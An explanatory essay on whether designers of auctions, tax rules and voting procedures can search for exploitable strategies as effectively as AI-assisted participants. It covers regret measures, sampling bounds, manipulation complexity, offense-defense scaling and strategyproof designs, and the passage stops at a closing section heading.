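# Can mechanism designers match the search power of AI participants?

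## Mechanisms, participants and what it means to search for a profitable strategy

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions into outcomes and payments. In an auction, the actions are bids, and the rules determine who gets the item and what the winner pays. Tax codes, stock exchanges, emissions-trading schemes and voting procedures are also mechanisms. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with writing such rules. The Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory* describes its aim as finding the best "rules of the game" for a given objective, such as profit, a fair allocation or a sound environment. Leonid Hurwicz, who began the field, shared the 2007 economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, who developed it. The designer is whoever writes the rules, such as a regulator, an auctioneer, an exchange, a platform or a legislature. The participants are the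 people, firms or AI agents that act under the rules for their own gain.

Designers have to predict strategic behaviour because participants hold information that designers lack. Economists call this private information a participant's type, and the most important part is how much the participant values the things on offer. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the same award gives the example of a piano sale. Erika owns a piano that Peter might buy, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Suppose both name a price at the same moment, and if Peter's is higher, the piano is sold at the price halfway between. If both named their true values, they would trade exactly when Peter values the piano more. But Erika does better by asking a little more than her true value, because the sales she loses would have earned her next to nothing and every other sale brings a higher price. Peter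 has the same reason to offer a little less. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism with voluntary participation can capture all the gains from trade in such a sale.

### The designer moves first

*Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) models the designer and participants as playing a two-stage game, which *Automated Mechanism Design in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik and Reeves, 2007) later formalized. In the first stage, the designer picks a setting θ, which may be a number, such as a tax rate, or a format, such as a first-price auction (the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid) or a second-price auction (the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid).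 In the second stage, the participants see θ and choose their strategies simultaneously, each knowing its own type. Each θ therefore creates a separate game among the participants, and the designer wants the θ whose game has the best outcome by the designer's own measure, averaged over the participants' possible types.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. The designer solves the problem backwards, working out an equilibrium for each θ and then comparing the results. A designer who could do this for every θ would lose nothing by moving first, because the participants' reply would be predictable. Vorobeychik and Reeves started from the case where nobody can do this, either because there are too many settings or because each game takes too much computing to solve. The designer then chooses θ based on a forecast of how participants will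 play, while the participants choose their strategies knowing the actual rules.

In *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information*, Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman (2012) tested only two-player games and judged each setting by a single equilibrium, although a game may have several. They note the usual justification, which is that the designer can suggest an equilibrium and no participant will gain by leaving it alone. But participants who can move together to another equilibrium with higher payoffs for them have no such reason to stay.

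### Best responses and regret

A participant's best response is the strategy that earns it most, given what the others do. *Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, solves the following case, put here in dollars. Ann and Ben compete for one item in a sealed-bid first-price auction. Each one's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and each knows only their own. The item is worth $80 to Ann, and Ben bids half his value, so his bid is between $0 and $50.

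| Ann's bid | Chance of winning | Profit if she wins | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (honest) | 100% | $0 | $0 |
| $50 | 100% | $30 | $30 |
| $40 | 80% | $40 | $32 |
| $30 | 60% | $50 | $30 |
| $20 | 40% | $60 | $24 |

Ann's best response is to bid $40. For any value v, a bid of s earns her (v − s) × 2s/100 on average, which peaks at s = v/2. Ben faces the same problem, so bidding half their value is each bidder's best response when the other does the same, and the two strategies form an equilibrium. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid rises to (n − 1)/n of the bidder's value.

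Economists call this bidding below one's value "shading", and a seller who ignores it will misjudge which auction format to use. With honest bids, this first-price auction would bring in $67 on average and a second-price auction would bring in $33. Honest bidding is best in the second-price auction, since a bidder's own bid never sets the price it pays. Once bidders in the first-price auction shade by half, its average revenue falls to $33 as well.

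Regret is the amount a participant gives up by keeping its present strategy instead of switching to its best response. Against Ben's halving, Ann's regret is $32 if she bids honestly and $2 if she bids $50. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, trained neural networks to design auctions and wanted auctions that reward honesty, so they measured the regret of honest bidding:

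regret = E [ max over v′ of u(v; v′, b) − u(v; v, b) ]

Here v is the bidder's true value, v′ is any value it might report instead, and b is the other bids, which stay fixed. The term u(v; v′, b) is the profit of a bidder with value v who reports v′, and E averages over values drawn from a known distribution. The formula uses the best misreport for each b separately, as if the bidder had hindsight. If Ann bids $80 and Ben bids $50, her regret is just under $30, since a bid a cent above his would have won. When regret is zero for every bidder, honest bidding is best whatever the others do.

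*Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (d'Eon, Newman and Leyton-Brown, 2024) evaluates a whole group of participants with NashConv, the sum of every participant's regret when each must choose a strategy without seeing the others' bids. If Ann and Ben both bid honestly, each could gain $8.33 on average by halving their bid while the other stays honest, so NashConv is $16.67. If both halve their bids, it is zero. NashConv counts only deviations by one participant at a time, so two colluding bidders may still profit by deviating together when it is zero.

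Searching for a profitable strategy means trying to find the most a participant could gain by deviating, which is its regret. Measuring regret exactly requires the true best response, and finding one takes an exhaustive search that d'Eon and colleagues consider infeasible in all but the smallest games. Any strategy found by a shorter search gives only a lower bound on regret, and *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) warns that in learned auctions the estimate can fall substantially below the true figure. Low measured regret can therefore mean either that no profitable deviation exists or that the search missed it.

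To count as an exploit, a profitable deviation must also defeat the designer's purpose. Bid shading in a first-price auction does not count, since sellers expect it and can allow for it when they choose the format.

### The search before launch

A designer can simulate the second stage before publishing a rule. In Vorobeychik and Reeves's procedure, the designer picks a candidate rule, approximately solves the game it creates, scores the outcome, and repeats with another candidate. After a set number of rounds, the designer keeps the best one.

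The search for a profitable strategy starts with a model of the rules and the participants, and the model has to leave out most of the rules. Spectrum auctions, in which governments sell radio licences, can have manuals of more than 50 pages and last for hundreds of rounds. With B possible bids in each of r rounds, the simulated game has B^r states. D'Eon and colleagues therefore advise starting with two or three products, no more than ten rounds and a small number of types per bidder. They recommend keeping the bidders' uncertainty about one another, because simulated bidders who knew each other's values often ended the auction in one round. They also recommend leaving out, where possible, any phase in which bidders can name arbitrary prices. A search of the simplified auction cannot find exploits that depend on an omitted phase.

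Next the designer needs strategies for the simulated participants. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, the analyst simulates combinations of strategies from a fixed set and looks for an equilibrium. In the outer loop, the analyst searches outside the set for a strategy that beats this equilibrium, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The new strategy joins the set and the inner loop runs again, until new strategies gain less than some threshold or time runs out. Stopping early can mislead because regret, the most a participant could gain by switching strategies, can rise before it falls. In one small game in their survey, adding four strategies in turn produces regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0.

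The designer then checks for profitable deviations by freezing the strategies of all the simulated participants except one and training that one to earn as much as it can against the rest. If it gains little, d'Eon and colleagues take this as some evidence that the strategies are hard to improve on, but not as proof of an equilibrium. During training, they also make the simulated bidders act at random about 1% of the time, which biases the results away from equilibria that depend on perfect coordination. In a real spectrum auction, such coordination would probably require illegal collusion, so this bias suits a forecast of lawful bidding. However, a designer worried about collusion would want to see those equilibria.

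Finally, the designer scores the outcome, changes a rule and starts again. The strategies need retraining each time, because changing a rule creates a new game with new best responses.

Language models have given designers another source of simulated participants. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) points out that with artificial agents a researcher can hold values, costs and information fixed and change only the order of moves or the way a market clears. *LLM Economist* (2025) presents a simulated population for optimising and auditing tax policy before release. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), large models without extended reasoning ranked auction formats by difficulty in the same order as human bidders, but the experiments did not support using them to predict revenue or rates of overbidding. The paper recommends them for screening designs,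 after a check that they reproduce known human results. These bidders are meant to imitate people, including their mistakes. A designer who expects AI agents to take part instead needs simulated participants that pursue profit as hard as the real ones will, whether or not they resemble humans.

Researchers call this way of choosing rules empirical mechanism design. It combines two ideas from the early 2000s. In automated mechanism design, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm treated the choice of rules as an optimisation problem for a computer. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers infer a game from simulations because they cannot write it down. The first study to use the name, by Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman in 2006, examined a tournament in which AI trading agents bought far too many supplies at the outset, even after the organisers changed the rules several times. The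 researchers simulated five levels of storage cost and concluded that no reasonable level would have prevented this. Later studies compared 14 reserve scores (minimum thresholds for bids) in search-advertising auctions and looked for the best interval between trades in a financial market. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, used statistical search to adjust a mechanism's parameters, and Gatchel and Wellman (2026), in *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design*, trained a single model to cover a range of settings. Most of this work tuned one or a few parameters against known strategies, which is a weaker test than searching for strategies nobody has thought of.

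### What "equally strong" would have to mean

Participants can run the same search. D'Eon and colleagues expect bidders to use trained agents to write a playbook for their human staff, and they have published their auction simulator for anyone to use. Whether a designer's agents are "equally strong" depends on at least the model, computing time, tools and expertise, knowledge of values, time available, and the reward for success. Spending more money would let a designer match some of these but not others.

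The AI model is the easiest thing for a designer to match. A designer can rent any model on general sale, though not one that a trading firm has built for its own use. Computing time costs money, sometimes a lot. One run of the supply-chain tournament took seven processor-hours, and the results were so noisy that analysts needed many runs. The designer must also divide its runs among all the candidate rules, while participants need to study only the published one.

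The designer has the real auction software and knows what each rule is for, while a participant may have to rebuild the auction from its manual. The participant knows its own industry better, but the designer can narrow that gap by hiring people who have worked there.

Participants' values are harder for the designer to learn. Standard models, including those of Dütting and colleagues and of Vorobeychik and Reeves, assume that the designer knows how values are distributed but not which values the actual participants hold. Gatchel and Wellman show that when simulated participants choose from a limited set of strategies, one of them can often gain by switching after it learns its own type, even if it had no reason to switch before. A designer can simulate many types and look for the best strategy for each, but cannot tell which types the actual participants will have. Vorobeychik and Reeves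 checked 50 sampled types to be 95% confident that at least 94% of types would lose at most a small amount by taking part. The remaining types, up to 6%, could lose more, and a participant with one of them would already know its type.

How long each side can search depends on the order of moves. The designer's pre-launch search ends when the rules take effect, but participants can keep studying the final text until bidding closes in a single auction, or for as long as the law stands in the case of a tax code. A designer who publishes a draft for comment gains time for more testing but gives participants the same extra time.

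Participants also have more to gain from finding a flaw than testers do. Spectrum auctions often raise billions of dollars, and a bidder keeps whatever its strategy saves, while testers on a regulator's staff earn the same salary whether or not they find a flaw. A bounty for reported exploits would narrow the difference, but a participant who can earn more by using an exploit than by reporting it has reason not to report it.

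## Theory: how much the designer and a participant each have to search

Before launch, a designer wants to know that no participant can gain much by departing from the expected strategy, whatever its type and rivals. A participant needs much less, because it has one type and one set of rivals and only has to find a strategy that does better than the expected one, even if a better one exists.

In Ann and Ben's first-price auction, a bidder that halves its bid against an honest rival gains $8.33 on average over all the values it might have. A bidder with value v gains v²/400, which is $1 at a value of $20 and $25 at a value of $100. The bidder with the highest possible value therefore stands to gain three times the average from finding this strategy.

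Finding any one exploit is no harder for the designer than for a participant with the same tools. The designer's job is larger because the designer has to find every exploit that would do serious damage.

### Counting the strategies

Suppose an auction sells m separate items and each bidder names a price for each one. If there are Q possible prices per item, a bidder can submit Q^m different sets of bids. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* shows that computing exact regret is infeasible in large auctions because checking every set of bids for n bidders takes time proportional to n × Q^m. With prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, Q is 1,000. The times below are for a computer that tries a billion sets of bids per second for one bidder.

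| Items | Sets of bids | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |
| 3 | 10^9 | one second |
| 5 | 10^15 | 12 days |
| 10 | 10^30 | about 30 trillion years |

Bidders have far more options to search in auctions that accept bids on packages of items. Ten items make 1,023 possible packages, and with 1,000 possible prices for each package, a bidder has 10^3069 sets of bids to choose from.

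A participant faces this count too, but only for its own values. It does not know its rivals' bids, so it has to average over guesses about them. In a two-item auction, a participant who makes a thousand guesses needs 10^9 trials. A designer checking every case would have to try all 10^6 possible bids for each bidder, for each of the 10^6 combinations of values that bidder might have, and for each of the 10^6 combinations its rival might have. With two bidders, that makes 2 × 10^18 trials, two billion times as many as the participant needs.

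Both sides can search more efficiently. *Bridging the Gap* proposes changing one bid at a time, which takes Q × m trials per bidder, or 10,000 for ten items. The largest gain from a single change never exceeds the true regret, and equals it when the best misreport alters only one bid. It falls short when a bidder wants several items and profits by changing several bids together. Adding up the one-item gains usually corrects some of the shortfall, but the sum is still an approximation. A designer who relies on this method can therefore miss exploits that require changing several bids together, and a participant who searches differently may find them.

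### Testing a sample of types

Instead of trying every possible rival, a designer can test against a random sample. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, worked out how many samples this takes. Their method draws N sets of rivals' types and assumes that the rivals bid honestly. For each pair of a true type and a reported type, it computes the average gain from the misreport over the N samples. The largest average gain over all pairs is the estimate:

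estimate = max over θ, θ′ of (1/N) × Σ [ u(θ′; rivals in sample j) − u(θ; rivals in sample j) ]

Here θ is the bidder's true type, θ′ is the type it reports, and u is its profit given the true type. Because the formula takes the maximum over true types, it estimates the $25 in Ann and Ben's auction rather than the $8.33. The designer can reuse the same N samples of rivals for every type, which removes a large part of its extra work in the exhaustive count.

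The error shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. For two bidders in a single-item first-price auction with values between $0 and $100, the theorem's bound on the sampling error at 95% confidence is about $15 with 10,000 samples, $1.80 with a million and $0.20 with 100 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error will often be smaller.

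A computer also cannot try every pair of types, so it tries those on a grid, and a coarse grid can miss a profitable bid. Balcan and colleagues illustrate this with a first-price auction, restated here in dollars. A bidder has a value of $100, and all the sampled rivals bid between $77.50 and $85. On a grid with steps of $25, the possible bids are $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100. The first four always lose and the last wins with no profit, so the test finds no gain, even though a bid just over $85 would have earned almost $15. A grid fine enough to match the sample, with steps that shrink roughly as 1/√N, avoids this problem as long as bidders' values do not bunch too tightly around a few points.

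The guarantees differ widely between auction formats. In the table, n is the number of bidders, and κ caps how tightly values can bunch, so a higher κ allows more bunching. The bounds leave out logarithmic factors.

| Mechanism | Bound on the error |
|---|---|
| First-price auction, one item | (n + 1/κ) / √N |
| Generalised second-price auction, the standard design for search advertising | (n^1.5 + 1/κ) / √N |
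| Uniform-price auction of m identical units, where all winners pay the same price | (nm² + 1/κ) / √N |
| First-price auction of packages made from ℓ items | ((n + 1)^(2ℓ) × √ℓ + 1/κ) / √N |

In the package auction, the number of items is in the exponent of the error bound's leading term. With two bidders, going from two items to ten multiplies that term by about a hundred million, and keeping the bound at the same level would take roughly 10^16 times as many samples. The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a designer might do well with far fewer samples, but the theorem would no longer guarantee the result.

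The estimate can also understate the gain to a bidder who finds out what its actual rivals intend to bid, because it averages over rivals. Balcan and colleagues do not estimate this worst case because samples from the distribution of types cannot measure it. Their estimate also requires samples from the real participants' distribution, which a designer may not have.

### Computational difficulty as a barrier

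A designer might be able to leave profitable strategies in a mechanism if they are hard enough to compute. Researchers have studied this idea most closely in voting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that picks one winner from three or more candidates sometimes rewards an insincere vote, unless one voter dictates the result or some candidate can never win.

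Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, give an example with 209 voters and three options, L, B and U. The example uses the Borda count, in which each voter gives two points to their first choice and one point to their second.

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 104 | L, B, U |
| 98 | B, L, U |
| 7 | U, B, L |

If everyone votes honestly, B wins with 307 points to L's 306. One supporter of L can force a tie by moving B from second place to last. But if all the supporters of L and B rank the other side's favourite last, U wins with 216 points, although 202 of the 209 voters like it least.

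Finding such a vote takes very little computation. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) describes a method that works for the Borda count and several other common rules. The manipulator knows how everyone else will vote and puts its favourite first. It then looks for any candidate it can place second without stopping the favourite from winning, does the same for third place, and continues until the ballot is full. If at any point no candidate fits, no successful ballot exists.

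They also found that a voting rule called second-order Copeland defeats this method. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head contests they win minus the number they lose. The second-order rule breaks ties by adding up the scores of the candidates that each tied candidate has beaten. Chess federations have used similar tie-breaks. A manipulator can no longer fill in a ballot one place at a time, because helping one candidate raises the tie-break score of everyone who has beaten that candidate. Counting the votes is still easy, but Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful insincere ballot is NP-complete. A proposed ballot can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every large election.

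The proof concerns the hardest elections, and most elections may be easy. Faliszewski and Procaccia collected several results that point this way:

- Most real elections have few candidates. Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 ways, so a single manipulator can simply try them all. Twenty candidates can be ranked in about 2 × 10^18 ways.
- Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed for a large family of rules that the size of the manipulating group usually settles the matter. When the group is much larger than the square root of the number of voters, a simple manipulation almost always works. When it is much smaller, almost none exists. In an election with a million voters, the dividing line is around a thousand.
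- Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied a manipulator who picks a ballot at random. With three candidates, this succeeds often enough to matter under any rule that treats the candidates alike, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship. Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel later extended the result to any number of candidates.

The random-ballot results assume that every voter's ranking is completely random, but real votes are not. Faliszewski and Procaccia therefore left open whether some sensible rule is usually hard to manipulate, although all the work they surveyed suggested that none is. They also warned that software agents have the patience and computing power for this kind of analysis and no moral obligation to vote honestly.

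Relying on complexity to protect a mechanism also makes the mechanism harder to test before launch. If a best response is hard for participants to compute, it is also hard for the designer's simulated participants. Their failure to find an exploit is then weak evidence that none exists, since a participant with a larger budget or a better method may still find one.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle*, approached the question from the designer's side. The revelation principle, a basic theorem of mechanism design, states that whatever a mechanism achieves in equilibrium, some mechanism that rewards honesty can also achieve. The honest version adds a stage to the original mechanism that asks each participant for its type and then plays its equilibrium strategy on its behalf, so lying would only make this stage play the wrong strategy. The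 argument assumes that participants could have worked out their equilibrium strategies in the original mechanism.

Dropping that assumption can help the designer. Balcan and colleagues summarize a result that, in some settings, a manipulable mechanism does better for the designer than any honest one if participants cannot solve a hard computing or communication problem, and as well as the best honest one if they can. AI participants strong enough to solve the problem would remove the benefit. The result shows only that such settings exist, so a designer cannot assume that a particular auction is one of them.

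### What happens when both sides search more

Suppose now that the exploits are within reach of both sides and that both sides spend more on looking for them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled this for software vulnerabilities. A system has N flaws. The attacker spends effort A and the defender spends effort D, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. Flaws that the defender finds are patched and become useless. The attacker's expected number of usable flaws is

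E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when each side spends 1 unit of effort, 2.5 when each spends 5, 1.6 at 8, and none at 10. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

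The effort needed for an attack changes in a similar way. To expect to find one usable flaw, the attacker needs 2 units of effort if the defender uses 5 units, 5 if the defender uses 8, and 10 if the defender uses 9.

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions and gave four conditions that together produce it. Full defensive effort at any point must stop an attack there. The defender must be able to reach full effort at every point. At lower levels of spending, some points must be open to the attacker. The whole attack must fail if it fails at every point. Missile defence probably breaks the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and too many of them would interfere with one another. If each interceptor stops a missile 80% of the time and the defender fires two at each missile, 4% get through. The defender then takes 4 hits from 100 missiles and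 40 from 1,000, so it does worse as both sides grow, even though the ratio of their spending stays the same.

A mechanism with a short, fixed rulebook resembles the software model, since a designer who finds an exploit can close it before launch and may be able to find them all. A tax code fits less well because each amendment may add loopholes, and Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the contest. They expect defenders to win in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones arise. Their model also has a single round in which both sides spend everything at once. A participant who keeps searching after the rules take effect raises A while D stays fixed. If there are ten flaws and the designer stopped at 8 units, that participant can eventually expect two usable flaws.

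*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the later advantage to defenders depends on whether they spend the money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software for finding vulnerabilities can also help attackers, and that the resulting shifts between offence and defence are sometimes unpredictable.

### An illustration with one exploit

The following numbers are the author's own illustration and do not come from any study. A mechanism contains one exploit. Each unit of search finds it with probability 0.01, and all searches are independent. The designer removes the exploit if it finds it before launch. The risk is therefore the probability that the designer misses the exploit and at least one participant finds it. With s units of search for the designer and for each of k participants, the risk is

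0.99^s × (1 − 0.99^(k × s))

| Units of search each | Designer misses the exploit | Risk with one participant | Risk with ten participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

As both sides spend more, the risk rises and then falls, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. With one participant, it peaks at 0.25, when each side spends 69 units. With ten, it peaks at 0.72, when each side spends 24. A designer who faces many participants is therefore most at risk when both sides have small, equal budgets.

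When each participant searches for 500 units, the number of participants hardly matters. Someone is almost certain to find whatever the designer missed, so the risk is almost equal to the designer's own chance of missing the exploit. That chance falls below 1% at 459 units, so the designer does not need to match the 5,000 units that the ten participants use between them.

How much search is enough depends on how hard the exploit is to find, which the designer does not know. If each unit finds it with probability 0.0001 instead, then at 500 units each the risk is 0.05 with one participant and 0.37 with ten. The designer would need about 46,000 units to bring its chance of missing the exploit below 1%. Finding nothing would also be much weaker evidence that the exploit does not exist. If the designer initially thought it 50% likely to exist, 500 fruitless units would lower that to 0.7% for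 an easier exploit, but only to 49% for a harder one. Most real mechanisms would contain both kinds. With ten easy exploits and ten hard ones, and 500 units each, ten participants would together find on average about 3.8 exploits that the designer had missed, nearly all of them hard.

The assumption of independent searches also matters. If the designer and the participants use the same AI model with similar instructions, they will tend to find the same things. In the extreme case, a participant with an equal budget repeats the designer's search step by step and finds nothing the designer hasn't already removed. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that correlated discoveries favour the defender, and thought that the discoveries of highly optimised tools might overlap more than those of human searchers. Evidence from software suggests that overlap between human searchers is low. Garfinkel and Dafoe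 cite Eric Rescorla's argument that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, and a RAND study that supports it but doesn't settle the matter.

Correlation between the two searches offers less protection when a participant searches for longer than the designer. If the designer stops at 100 units and a participant follows the same path to 200, the risk is 0.23, against 0.32 if the two searches were independent. If the designer and participants all use the same model, the exploits it cannot find stay undiscovered only until one participant uses a different model, hires an expert, or runs next year's model on rules that are still in force. A designer can reduce this risk by testing with several models that fail in different ways.

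### Equal computing power between participants

Equal power can also cause problems among the participants. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) studied two players who each commit in advance to a sequence of moves that repeats forever. A player's computing power is the length of the sequence before it repeats. Li and Deng asked whether the players can get close to an equilibrium as both become very powerful.

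Their example is Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. One player earns 1 if the coins match, the other earns 1 if they differ, and the loser earns nothing. Suppose the player who wants a match repeats heads-tails and the other repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, every move in the first pattern meets every move in the second exactly once, so each player in effect faces a random opponent and earns 1/2 per round. The player who wants a match could earn 2/3 by always showing tails. This gain of 1/6 shrinks towards zero as the patterns grow longer.

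When their patterns have equal length, the players repeat the same pairs of moves in every cycle. At least one player earns 1/2 or less and could switch to a pattern that wins every round. That player would therefore gain at least 1/2 by switching, however powerful the players become. Li and Deng proved that two players of nearly equal power can reach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game exactly when their power always differs slightly.

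They then let players use less power than they have. In Matching Pennies, this rules out equilibrium whatever the players' maximum power. The player with the longer pattern can shorten it to match the other's and win every round, which gains it more than 1/3 unless it already earns at least 2/3. In that case, the other player earns at most 1/3 and can gain at least 1/3 by reversing every move.

Li and Deng interpret the endless adjustment as a form of trade, which explains the question in their title about whether AI will trade. For a mechanism designer, the result suggests that identical agents simulated against each other may keep adjusting without settling into an outcome that the designer can score. But the model has only two players, no private information and no designer. The players also cannot randomise. If both tossed real coins in Matching Pennies, they would be in equilibrium straight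 away.

### What only the designer can do

The designer chooses the mechanism, which the comparisons so far treat as given. A participant has to search the game it is in or stay out, while a designer who finds an exploit can close it or replace the rule.

The designer can also make the game smaller. Cutting the number of prices per item from 1,000 to 10 reduces the sets of bids in a ten-item auction from 10^30 to 10^10, which a computer can try in ten seconds at a billion per second. Both sides can then search every set of bids, so neither gains an advantage from more computing power. But bidders limited to ten prices cannot say exactly what an item is worth to them, so it may not go to the bidder who values it most. The designer could also remove the free-form bidding phases that d'Eon and colleagues advise against simulating, so that the simulation matches the real auction.

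The designer also has an advantage in testing, because a failed experiment wastes only computing time. A participant who tries a strategy in a live auction risks money and may reveal the strategy to its rivals. This advantage shrinks once the rules are public, because participants can then simulate the auction too. It remains for strategies that depend on how real rivals react, although the designer can't reliably simulate those reactions either.

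The designer's greatest advantage is that it can sometimes choose a mechanism for which a proof replaces the search. In a second-price auction, for example, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. Bidding above your value changes the result only when the runner-up's bid is also above your value, and then you win at a loss. Bidding below your value changes the result only when you would have won at a profit, and then you lose the item. This argument covers every value, every bid and any number of rivals, so no amount of computing power lets a participant find a bid that does better than its true value.

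Designers can also prove a limit on how much bidders could gain by misreporting in an auction that a computer has designed. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) starts from neural networks trained to run auctions with low regret. It modifies them so that they can be represented exactly as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. Solving the program gives an upper bound on what a bidder could gain from any misreport, whereas searching for profitable misreports gives only a lower bound.

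In auctions of two items with one or two bidders, a search of 1,000 improvement steps found average gains of 53% to 84% of the certified bound. In one two-bidder auction, the search found 0.009 and the bound was 0.014, on a scale where each item is worth between 0 and 1. The true average gain lies between what the search found and the bound, so the searches missed little in these small cases.

Each certificate covers one combination of the bidders' true values, and average solve times ranged from a few hundredths of a second to about 26 seconds. The designer still has to sample values, as in Balcan and colleagues' method, but it no longer risks overlooking a misreport for each sample. The largest auctions in the experiments had three bidders and three items.

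A proof that honest bidding is best holds only under the assumptions of its model. Balcan and colleagues note that in practice, honest bidding may stop being best if working out one's own value is costly, if bidders dislike risk, or if the seller uses this year's bids to set the terms of next year's auction. They add that auctions with such proofs may require bidders to value every package or reveal information they would prefer to keep private. Nearly all the package auctions in use when Balcan and colleagues wrote were open to manipulation.

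Balcan and colleagues' most telling example is the "incentive auction", which the United States used to buy broadcasting licences back from television stations. As some commentators said, it was obviously safe from manipulation for an owner with one station who could only sell or keep it. But many owners had several stations, and a station could also choose to move to a less desirable part of the spectrum. With those facts included, the auction is open to manipulation on Balcan and colleagues' account, and a participant could have found this out by reading the list of owners.

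## Theory and estimation: what participants know about their own values

An owner of several television stations knew its own position in the incentive auction before it did any calculations. A simulation can compute what a bidder with a given value should do, but the value must be supplied as an input. With more computing time, a designer can try more strategies for each bidder type and draw more types from an assumed distribution, but the distribution has to come from another source, such as past bids, engineering estimates, interviews or guesswork.

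### A rule that looks safe

Suppose a government sells two identical licences. The two highest bids win, and each licence costs the highest losing bid. As in a second-price auction, bidding honestly is best for anyone who wants only one licence. The designer believes that 99 in 100 bidders want only one.

Two of three bidders want one licence each, and their values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The third, Clara, values one licence at $100 and a second at $60. If she bids her true value for both, her $60 bid is often the highest losing bid and sets the price of the licence she wins. A second bid of b dollars lowers her average profit by 40 × (b/100)² dollars, so her best response is to bid for just one licence.

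| | Clara bids $100 and $60 | Clara bids $100 once |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's average profit | $52.27 | $66.67 |
| Seller's average revenue | $109.87 | $66.67 |
| Chance that Clara wins a second licence | 36% | 0% |

Clara gains $14.40. Averaged over the types the designer assumed, the regret of honest bidding is only about 14 cents per bidder, so a designer who tolerates regret of up to a dollar would approve the rule. But when Clara participates, the seller loses $43.

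More search makes the designer more likely to find bidders like Clara. A sample of 100 types has a 37% chance of containing none, while a sample of 1,000 almost certainly contains about ten. If the designer then looks at the largest gain instead of the average, as Balcan and colleagues do, the $14.40 shows up. But a designer who gave such bidders zero probability will never draw one. A designer who finds the exploit must still decide whether to change the rule, which depends on how many bidders are actually like Clara, and the simulation cannot measure that.

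Averaging hid the same kind of gain in the simulated search-advertising auction that Gatchel and Wellman studied. In the equilibria they accepted, no bidder could gain more than 0.01 on average by switching to another of the ten strategies. But a bidder gained more than that when it chose among the same ten strategies based on which of five bands its type fell into.

### Rules that do not depend on beliefs

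In a first-price auction, Ann can work out her best bid only if she knows how Ben's values are distributed and how he will bid, which depends on what he believes about her. Economists usually assume that such facts are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The economist Robert Wilson objected to this assumption in 1987. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, quote his view that progress depends on "successive reductions in the base of common knowledge". The advice that rules should not rely on fine details of participants' beliefs is now called the Wilson doctrine.

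Small changes in bidders' beliefs can overturn a designer's conclusions. Ann and Ben's auction earned $33 on average under both the first-price and the second-price format. Bergemann and Morris describe a model by Hanming Fang and Stephen Morris in which each bidder also receives a noisy signal of the other's value. In that model, the two formats no longer earn the same revenue, and neither consistently earns more.

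In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris asked what a designer can achieve whatever the participants believe. They found that if the designer wants one outcome for each combination of types, honesty must remain best for every participant even after learning everyone else's type. The same holds if participants care about money in the usual way and the designer can set payments freely. This result can fail when payments must balance, so that the designer neither adds nor keeps money. Where each participant's value depends only on its own information, the condition means that honesty is best whatever the others do, as in a second-price auction. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), under a regularity condition, a seller who knows the distribution of values but plans for the worst possible beliefs cannot earn more than it would with the best rule of this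 kind.

A rule of this kind would stop Clara's exploit. If each winner pays the bids it displaces, Clara pays the lower rival's bid for one licence and the sum of both rivals' bids for two. The second licence then costs her the higher rival's bid, so she wants it only when that bid is below $60, and bidding honestly gets her that result. The designer does not need to know how common bidders like Clara are.

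### What robustness costs

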